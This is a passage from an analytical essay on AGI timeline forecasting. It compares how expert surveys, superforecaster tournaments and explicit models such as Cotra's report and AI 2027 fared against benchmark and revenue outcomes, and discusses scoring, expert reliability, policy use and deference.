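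Experts and superforecasters also disagreed, under every condition, about the chance of four extreme events, such as the world's energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap.

The written reasons help explain why. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that even AGI would change energy use that much, because it would face physical and technical barriers and people would intervene. So the two groups' answers to the conditional question still differed partly over whether AGI had arrived and partly over what it would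 do. METR could have separated these disagreements by asking participants to assume AGI explicitly.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on a larger scale. Its final sample included 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants estimated how likely an expert panel was to choose each of three AI scenarios for 2030, which were much like LEAP's. Asking for this probability avoided the earlier confusion with shares of the vote. Participants then forecast the American economy, both overall and under each scenario.

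The separate forecasts can show disagreements that an overall forecast hides. For example, three economists might all expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 4% growth if it happens, so the overall forecast is 2.2%. The second expects the same growth in each case but gives rapid progress a 40% chance, which makes the overall forecast 2.8%. The third also forecasts 2.8% overall, but gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 10% growth. News about AI capabilities could settle the first two economists' disagreement, which is only about how likely rapid progress is. It would not settle whether rapid progress would bring 4% growth, as the second expects, or 10%, as the third does.

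Karger and colleagues found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. On average, economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Their median forecast for annual economic growth in the late 2040s under that scenario was 3.5%, compared with 5.3% among AI experts. Respondents who expected growth to stay near its usual rate wrote about slow adoption, ageing populations, infrastructure shortages and the long time that earlier technologies took to affect the economy.

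An economist who forecasts ordinary growth may still expect very capable AI quite soon, so economists' caution doesn't necessarily imply a long timeline for AGI. The study doesn't identify which questions, if settled, would change participants' views about the date, because they gave probabilities for the scenarios but didn't say what they would conclude from particular advances in AI.

Such detailed surveys are hard to run with many people. Participants needed about eight hours, and Karger and colleagues paid the experts $100 an hour for up to ten hours. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 (3%) finished, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. The team could correct for this by weighting their answers, but not for whatever makes someone willing to spend a working day on forecasts about AI. A large survey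 could avoid most of this burden by giving each respondent just one condition. ESPAI's respondents could estimate when HLMI will arrive, then estimate again assuming that AI can complete month-long research projects by a given year. With more than a thousand answers, researchers could compare many such conditions.

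## How surveys and arguments have fared against events

Nobody can measure the accuracy of a predicted arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) until AGI arrives. But the same forecasters have predicted test scores, mathematical results and company revenue, and enough of those predictions can now be checked to compare the forecasters' accuracy.

### Scoring a probability

A single event rarely proves a probability wrong. Someone who gave 30% to an event that then happened may have judged the odds perfectly well. Scorers therefore average over many predictions, often with the Brier score:

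score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. In the long run, forecasters get the best score by stating the probability they believe.

For dates and quantities, scorers can check where each result fell within the forecaster's predicted range. About half of all results should fall above a good forecaster's medians, and about a tenth above the 90th percentile. The check works only with many unrelated questions. If one new kind of model does unexpectedly well on five tests, the forecaster's five misses count as one surprise because they share a cause.

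A good record on such questions is only indirect evidence about AGI. Suppose a reader thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as later, and AI then gets a high score on a mathematics test. If that score had a 60% chance on the early view and a 40% chance on the late one, the reader should now give the early view 60%. If the score was equally likely on both views, even an impressive score should not change the reader's estimate.

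### Milestones in the researcher surveys

AI Impacts' oldest survey of researchers, from 2016, did fairly well at first. In 2023, the Asterisk magazine article *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones and concluded that the researchers' overall view of progress had been "just right". By then, AI had begun to write high-school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or beat the best Angry Birds players.

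Later rounds contain some large errors, all of them in the same direction:

| Survey | Milestone | Year given a 50% chance | Year AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Simple Python code | about 2027 | 2023 or 2024 |
| 2023 | Simple Python code | 2025 | 2023 or 2024 |
| 2023 | Long-unsolved mathematics problem | after 2047 | 2026 |
| 2024 | Long-unsolved mathematics problem | about 2054 | 2026 |

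The Python milestone required AI to write short, readable code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, AI may have managed this in 2023 and certainly had by 2024. Some researchers in the 2023 round may therefore have been predicting something that AI could already do. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to count a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried, so the researchers were even further behind by that standard.

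The same definition makes other milestones hard to score. If no leading laboratory tries to build a system that plays Angry Birds, the lack of such a system doesn't prove that the task is infeasible.

The error about mathematics is much larger. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could take a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human help. In the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and reported in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening within about thirty years. In September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The survey estimate doesn't show how much probability respondents gave to such an early solution, so the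 error is easier to state in years than as a score.

In 2023, researchers also expected this milestone to come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If they had been right about the order, AI would now be able to do every other task. It can't, so they misjudged which tasks are hard for AI as well as how fast it would improve. The early solution is a reason to doubt the 2047 date for HLMI, but it doesn't show how much to change that date.

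### Tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI and other risks. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three questions concerned the best scores that AI would reach by mid-2025 on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* recalls that both groups underestimated progress on all three. In its 2025 scoring of the tournament, the institute published the probabilities they had given to results as high as the actual ones:

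| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

No single result here is strong evidence against the superforecasters, since even a good forecaster sees an outcome they gave a 9% chance about once in eleven such questions. If the three tests were independent, a good forecaster would see all three results fall in the top fifth of their predicted range less than 1% of the time. But the tests are closely related, because the same language models improved on all of them, so the superforecasters' record looks poor but not hopeless. The experts did better on every test.

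The superforecasters had also underestimated how fast the causes of progress would grow. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, their answers imply that training budgets grow 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Their answers also imply that algorithms become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, and the experts' answers imply 1.4 to 1.7 times. Epoch AI later estimated about three times. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Correcting these inputs while keeping their reasoning would give an earlier date.

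The institute's newer panel, LEAP, made similar errors over much shorter periods. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The panel's four-year error amounted to only about three problems on the test. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a model that can solve a third of all such problems will often score 20% or 47% by luck, so the direction of the panel's error is clearer than its size.

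In April and May 2026, LEAP's participants also predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. From a baseline of 1.5 hours, the median predictions were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

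The experts' median implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019. If they had instead extended the trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, they would have predicted a horizon of about 5.8 hours. They could have done this without special insight into AI, by deciding which part of a published graph to trust.

Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a tournament on the website Metaculus that offered prize money for predictions about AI. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus found that the forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average across all questions.

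Revisions are another sign of how well forecasters use evidence. If they have used everything they know, they shouldn't be able to guess which way their next revision will go. In 2020 the Metaculus median for AGI was 50 years away, and 80,000 Hours reports that by February 2026 it was 2033. Such a large shift suggests that the early forecasters missed something. But over the year before February 2026, the median date became two years later, so anyone who expected it to keep getting earlier would have been wrong.

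### Dated predictions from arguments

The date in Cotra's 2020 report can't be checked yet, but its forecast for effective compute can. Cotra's assumptions implied a rise of about 600-fold in five years, while Epoch AI's later estimate implies about 140,000-fold. By that estimate, developers had reached Cotra's 2029 level by 2025. Cotra, using an explicit argument, underestimated progress for much the same reason as the superforecasters, who also expected algorithms to improve slowly.

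Cotra's recent predictions have erred in the same direction. The predicted 24-hour time horizon soon looked too low. Cotra also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That test is precise, but a journal's decision can come long after the proof. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes deciding that the prediction had clearly failed, then finding on a closer look that the case was more ambiguous.

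*AI 2027* is the main example of an argument whose dates were too early. It predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario also valued the leading AI company at $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Its prediction for the leading company's annual revenue was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion.

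Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on their grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, although they consider those figures less informative. An error in the original forecast also affects the grade. METR's time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had mistakenly published.

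The grade also changed over time. By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later. But according to Lifland and colleagues, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November 2026 came five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their newer model had given it a chance of less than 4%, which means a Brier score of at least 0.92 if METR is right.

The group's forecasts were too fast in 2025, and after it corrected them, they were too slow about the process on which its argument depends. This record is mixed, but other people can see what went wrong by comparing the predicted growth of each input with what happened, which they can't do with a survey answer of 2054.

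### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked its readers and followers to predict the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median predictions for the end of 2025 were good on most benchmarks:

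| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
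| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some participants answered before they knew the results of OpenAI's o3 model, so they started from scores of 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.

The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that they would still have forecast only $19.2 billion if they had started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, and applied the threefold growth that the more optimistic among them expected. They also expected the public to become much more worried than it did. Even people who follow AI closely can underestimate how fast one of its effects will arrive and overestimate another.

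They did no better than chance at predicting whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and OpenAI's decisions depended on its policies as well as its models.

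People who expected HLMI by 2030 usually predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. Cotra came third out of 413, and members of the AI Futures Project also did well overall. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists Jonas Vollmer in 10th place, Thomas Larsen in 16th and Kokotajlo in 41st, though each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress.

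The AI Futures Project remarks that a naive reading of these forecasters' roughly accurate benchmark predictions would put HLMI on track for 2030, their median date. The same reasoning would also support the later dates of people who predicted benchmarks equally well. Forecasters who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about AGI, as Epoch AI explains. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, have very different timelines, largely because Erdil thinks benchmark scores reveal less about progress towards AGI. Another year of accurate benchmark forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement.

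### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' predictions over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

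The comparison includes Todd's own forecasts, which were higher than most on LEAP. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. But Todd's forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would be 6 hours at the end of 2026 still looked on track in October.

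Todd attributes much of this to two mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as tiny, though it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This second mistake leads people to underestimate progress most when scores are still low, as they were on LiveCodeBench Pro.

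Revenue forecasts were too low as well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all frontier companies may prove too high. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

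Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and so has a stake in the conclusion that others underestimated the pace of progress. The published numbers support that conclusion for benchmarks and revenue, but they cover one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually predicts high numbers will look skilled. A similar comparison over a slow period might rank the company leaders last.

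### Better arguments or faster expectations

Few of these results compare argument with opinion directly. The AI Digest survey forecasts were mostly accurate, while Cotra's 2020 forecast for effective compute, which came from a detailed model, was far too low. In Epoch AI's 2023 review of long-range forecasts, the models gave much later dates than the judgements did. If recent progress makes early dates more plausible, the judgements did better in that comparison.

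Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a nearly direct comparison between two groups that both gave opinions. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest's forecasters correctly expected a score of 40% by the end of that year. Several months later, most LEAP panellists expected a score below Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. The AI Digest group had much shorter timelines than LEAP's experts, but its members with later dates did just as well as the others. This suggests that following AI closely and knowing the recent trend helped more than expecting fast progress.

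The errors therefore don't show that arguments beat opinions. They count most clearly against forecasters who relied on old trends or assumed that hard tests would stay hard, whether or not they put those assumptions into a model. Forecasters usually did better with the very simple argument that the recent trend would continue.

A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same questions on the same day, with the same information. A forecasting organisation could recruit people who expect AGI soon and people who expect it later, and randomly assign half of each group to forecast from judgement alone. The other half would first write down a trend, its growth rate and a reason to expect the trend to continue or change. If the people who wrote out an argument forecast better in both groups, the improvement would be due to the argument. If the people who expected AGI soon forecast better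 whichever method they used, their advantage would come from their expectations.

Everyone would need to give full probability distributions and commit to a scoring rule in advance, so that nobody could choose the most flattering average afterwards. The organisation should also score a simple extension of the recent trend, because a complicated model that is no more accurate than that adds nothing. The questions should include areas where AI might disappoint, such as robotics, hiring and public opinion, because almost any optimist would score well if the questions covered only software benchmarks from 2025 and 2026.

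A forecasting contest would be more informative about AGI if some questions covered how higher test scores lead to changes in the world. For example, forecasters could predict how long the leading companies will keep hiring programmers after AI first completes month-long software projects. Lifland and Erdil would probably give very different answers, even if they made the same predictions for every benchmark.

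## When to trust opinion and when to trust argument

Nobody has yet fairly compared judgement with explicit argument as ways of forecasting AI. Studies of experts in other fields give some guidance, because experts are much more reliable at some kinds of task than at others.

### The conditions for good judgement

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) summarise the conditions for reliable expert judgement in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, drawing on work by the psychologists James Shanteau (1992) and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009). Experts do well on tasks that they repeat often, that have fairly predictable results and that they can break into parts. It helps if they have objective methods of analysis and agree about what they are looking at. Feedback is especially important because experts who soon learn whether each guess was right can correct their mistakes. Their performance drops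 sharply when feedback comes late or never.

People forecasting AGI meet almost none of these conditions, unlike people forecasting tomorrow's rain, who meet nearly all of them. AGI will arrive at most once, and the only forecasters who have had any feedback are those whose predicted dates have already passed. The only condition Armstrong and Sotala find clearly in AGI forecasters' favour is that everyone expects them to make some errors.

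The conditions apply to tasks rather than people, so a researcher's opinion can deserve trust on one question and not on another. An engineer who has guessed the results of hundreds of training runs and then seen them probably has good instincts about the next one. LEAP's panellists also get feedback on their benchmark forecasts, often within a year or so. But people don't learn from this practice how far a benchmark is from AGI.

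Armstrong and Sotala recommend that forecasters break the problem down and practise on related questions that have answers. They add that when experts do badly, a simple formula often does better, even if it only applies the experts' own criteria. This is a good reason to write an argument down, since people may know what matters but combine it inconsistently. However, researchers could compare formulas with experts only where they knew the outcomes, and nobody can yet check a formula for AGI that way.

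### A misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also looked for signs of skill in 257 predictions about AI, dating back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline that Armstrong could reduce to a single date for human-level AI.

Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which doesn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* likewise reports almost no correlation between people's age and how long they expected to wait. About a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead, so the data gave somewhat more support to another theory, that people always predict AI about twenty years away because that is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong.

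The most damaging result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, which Grace posted in 2016, explains that the public spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread its "expert authority" column, which apparently marked predictions based on an expert's unexplained judgement, as a list of experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that this was an error.

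Armstrong then compared groups of people according to what they did:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups do look different. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because of what they have learned, or they may have chosen the work because they already expected it soon, so the difference doesn't show that they know more.

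Armstrong and Sotala were also struck that 15 already failed predictions looked much like the rest. But a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so a set of failed predictions will include few that were made long before their predicted dates, however skilled the predictors were. The simpler finding that predictions were often fifty years apart is more robust, and it means many of them must be badly wrong.

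AI Impacts adds that people who make public predictions give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. This is a point in favour of surveys, because they also reach researchers who have no striking prediction to announce.

### Why an argument might be better

Some forecasters assume that AGI will come from hard work and money, while others assume that it needs an unexpected idea. Armstrong and Sotala think people can predict fairly well how long hard work will take. Even video games, which require plenty of invention, usually come out reasonably close to the announced date. New ideas are much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. Mathematicians seldom try to guess when somebody will solve such a problem.

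An argument from computing power assumes that hard work is enough to build AGI, so it is convincing only if it gives a reason to think that no essential idea is missing. Armstrong and Sotala found that people often left this step out. Readers can at least notice the omission in a written argument, but they can't tell from a bare date such as "2045" whether the researcher considered missing ideas.

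*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel on which most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively answered. One named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50% to 60%, and a paper soon reported up to 70%.

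Yudkowsky concluded that most claims about AGI being near or far came from "no models" of future progress, rather than wrong ones. If a model can rule out AGI for decades, it should easily rule out some lesser achievement for two years. This test is a little unfair, because distant events can be easier to predict than near ones. We can be fairly sure that next July will be warmer than next January, but less sure that Tuesday will be warmer than Monday. But people who have such a reason for confidence should be able to state it.

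He also thinks researchers estimate how long AGI would take to build with the tools they have now, even though the tools keep improving. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then helped achieve it in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. If the leaders of a field can be this wrong, a researcher with average knowledge is unlikely to do better.

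One reply to Yudkowsky compared invention to rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If inventions arrive like this, "fifty years" can be a sensible estimate until the invention arrives. That estimate would still imply about a 4% chance of success within two years, so Wright's surprise alone doesn't show that his estimate was bad. Yudkowsky also chose Wright and Fermi as examples because they were so wrong.

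His essay gives readers a reason to distrust unexplained dates. But he also thinks people can rarely predict the timing of an invention confidently more than a year or two ahead, so the essay doesn't support believing a date just because somebody has explained it.

Karnofsky objects to relying only on AI researchers because forecasting AGI isn't their job. Such forecasts involve neuroscience, economics, history and probability as well as machine learning, and in 2021 no academic field covered the whole question. Karnofsky suggests that asking only people who build AI is like asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. The companies know part of the answer, but making a technology is different from forecasting its effects. Several organisations now specialise in forecasting AI, which partly fills the gap left by academia, but their staff have had no more feedback about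 the arrival of AGI than anyone else.

Even a member of the 2016 ESPAI survey team said in a forum comment that Cotra's report seemed more informative than the survey about when AGI will arrive. The commenter reasoned that if three-quarters of the answers have to be totally wrong, the remaining quarter isn't much more likely to be right than an answer almost nobody gave.

### Why opinion still counts

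Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that inaccurate individual predictions can still combine into a good estimate, since averaging may cancel some of the errors. Even so, Grace doesn't recommend acting on the exact numbers, and thinks urgent, more careful analysis is often a better response. The survey can also answer questions that an argument about computing power can't. For instance, its results disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

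Arguments usually come from far fewer people than survey answers do. Karnofsky agreed in 2021 that the discussion of transformative AI was small, homogeneous and insular. In 2022, Simon and Vasco found in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* that six of the nine main pieces behind Karnofsky's forecast were analyses from Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was co-chief executive. Outside experts had reviewed most of the technical reports, but some of these experts belonged to the same small community. Cotra's seven reviewers included a member of DeepMind's AGI safety team, a visiting researcher at Anthropic and someone with a grant for AI safety research. Davidson's reviewers were mostly academic philosophers and economists, who were perhaps less likely to share Open Philanthropy's assumptions.

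Simon and Vasco judged Karnofsky's numbers reasonable, but wanted an explanation of how they followed from the reports. They fitted curves to the three reports that gave explicit probabilities and combined them in several ways. They got a chance of transformative AI by 2060 of between 11% and 42%, compared with Karnofsky's 50%. They thought the difference was defensible, partly because their curves were less accurate around 2060. Still, Karnofsky used his own judgement to turn the detailed arguments into one forecast, and readers couldn't check that step.

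Karnofsky answers the charge of insularity by saying that wider attention would help to fix it. People with devastating objections may not bother to criticise an obscure idea, so an argument has to become better known before people find its flaws. People slowly found the flaws in Cotra's forecast for algorithms this way.

### Three forecasters who knew the arguments

People who have studied the arguments closely still disagree about the date, which suggests that good arguments aren't enough to settle it. By 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. In a three-hour written dialogue, also titled *AI Timelines*, they estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

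Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model in which the date depends on how much computing power AGI needs. Kokotajlo thought training would need much less, because most of it could use short tasks that give immediate feedback. He suggested 100 trillion short examples and only 100 million tasks of a million seconds (about twelve days) each. If a short example takes one second, the two parts contain equal amounts of experience, and the average example lasts two seconds. Training on the same number of examples, all twelve days long, would take about 500,000 times as much experience.

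By then Cotra agreed that most of the training could probably be done on short tasks. But she thought models were still bad at learning from examples in a prompt and too easy to trick, so companies would need larger models and more tinkering. She also expected spending on computing power to grow quickly for only a few more years, until the supply of chips became the limit. Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably arrive before that limit was reached, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive later.

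Erdil said that he would more or less agree with Cotra if he fully trusted this kind of model. But he gave only a 50% chance that it captured most of what mattered, and expected a much longer wait if it didn't. Suppose the model implies an 85% chance within 40 years, and that the chance is 15% if the model is wrong. The overall chance is then

0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%

Someone who accepts the model can therefore have a median of 13 years, while someone who half trusts it has a median of 40. Better estimates of the model's inputs would do little to resolve that disagreement. Erdil was also generally suspicious of arguments with wild conclusions, whereas Kokotajlo thought models and debate were better guides than that suspicion.

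The discussion was still useful. Kokotajlo admitted that he had overestimated how effectively companies would pursue the fastest route to AGI. All three also found a point of agreement that they would not have discovered by exchanging dates. Each would substantially shorten their timeline if AI got much better at applying what it had learned to new tasks, for example if a system trained on one genre of video game could quickly learn another.

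Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates later moved closer together. Their answers in 2023 had implied 2027 for Kokotajlo and 2063 for Erdil. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives their medians as 2030 and 2045. The comparison is rough, because Kokotajlo's newer date is for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter milestone than automating remote jobs. His forecasts moved earlier again after METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

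Formal models also disagree. The median dates from Cotra's and Davidson's models were decades apart. Ord points out that every leading estimate in Epoch AI's 2023 review had at least fifty years between its 10% and 90% points.

*Broad Timelines* concludes that people should respond to lasting expert disagreement with a broad timeline, and gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. In a forum discussion of the piece, one commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and said that deferring to other experts didn't make this estimate much later.

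Someone who has examined a disputed premise and found a clear mistake has good reason to favour one side. But a reader who can't tell whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right about the model should give weight to both.

### Whether the numbers are worth using

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that precise-looking forecasts can mislead governments. They discuss the probability of extinction, not the arrival of AGI, but their objections cover both surveys and models.

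Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory behind them. By contrast, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact by combining physics with data on thousands of small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain far weaker than the assumptions behind asteroid models. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Averaging forecasts doesn't remove bias if most forecasters share the same biases, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to ignore surveys that merely report a combined number.

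They also doubt that a forecaster's good record on other questions can justify a very small probability. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than someone who always reported the true figure.

These objections are weaker against forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because computing power, algorithms and time horizons leave a record that forecasters can extend, however imperfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the definitions are meaningful. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number only because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer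 science, which they thought were little guide to whether AI could replace workers. But the problem with small probabilities still applies to the earliest part of a timeline, because no ordinary track record can show whether a forecaster should put the chance of AGI next month at 1% or 0.01%.

Their other objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can assess, which is a reason to prefer an argument to a poll even if both give the same date. If a minister explains the premises of an argument to a company that has to obey a new rule, the company can dispute them. It has much less to dispute if the minister can only report that a typical researcher said 2047.

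Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman disclosed working for Metaculus. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

A government that refuses to choose a date for AGI still assumes something about when AI will replace programmers if it plans to spend fifteen years training new ones. Ord compares officials who choose whichever credible timeline suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, then plans as if it won't. Karnofsky argues that if AI develops quickly, a strong expert consensus may come too late to be useful. These arguments justify using rough probabilities, but not treating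 the difference between 2047 and 2050 as meaningful.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less emphasis on when AI will reach a given ability. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. They want better evidence about these bottlenecks and about AI that improves itself, and are founding a research organisation to gather it. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes an AI tool for predicting sepsis that appeared accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt these tools slowly.

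If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a government that knew exactly when AGI would arrive still would not know when most jobs will change. But the date would matter a great deal to people who worry that an AI company could lose control of its own system, because that could happen before the rest of society adopts the system.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Many people combine surveys and arguments into a single estimated date, which can easily count the same evidence twice. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when all of them came from the same ten or so people. This could make everyone overconfident.

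Deference means adopting someone's estimate because that person holds it, without assessing the reasons. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two online forums answered questions about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came next.

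Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who consults all three therefore gets fewer than three independent opinions. The survey can't show how common deference is, since anyone could take part and the line between deferring and having one's own view was vague. Some respondents may also have named themselves because they were embarrassed to admit they had no independent view.

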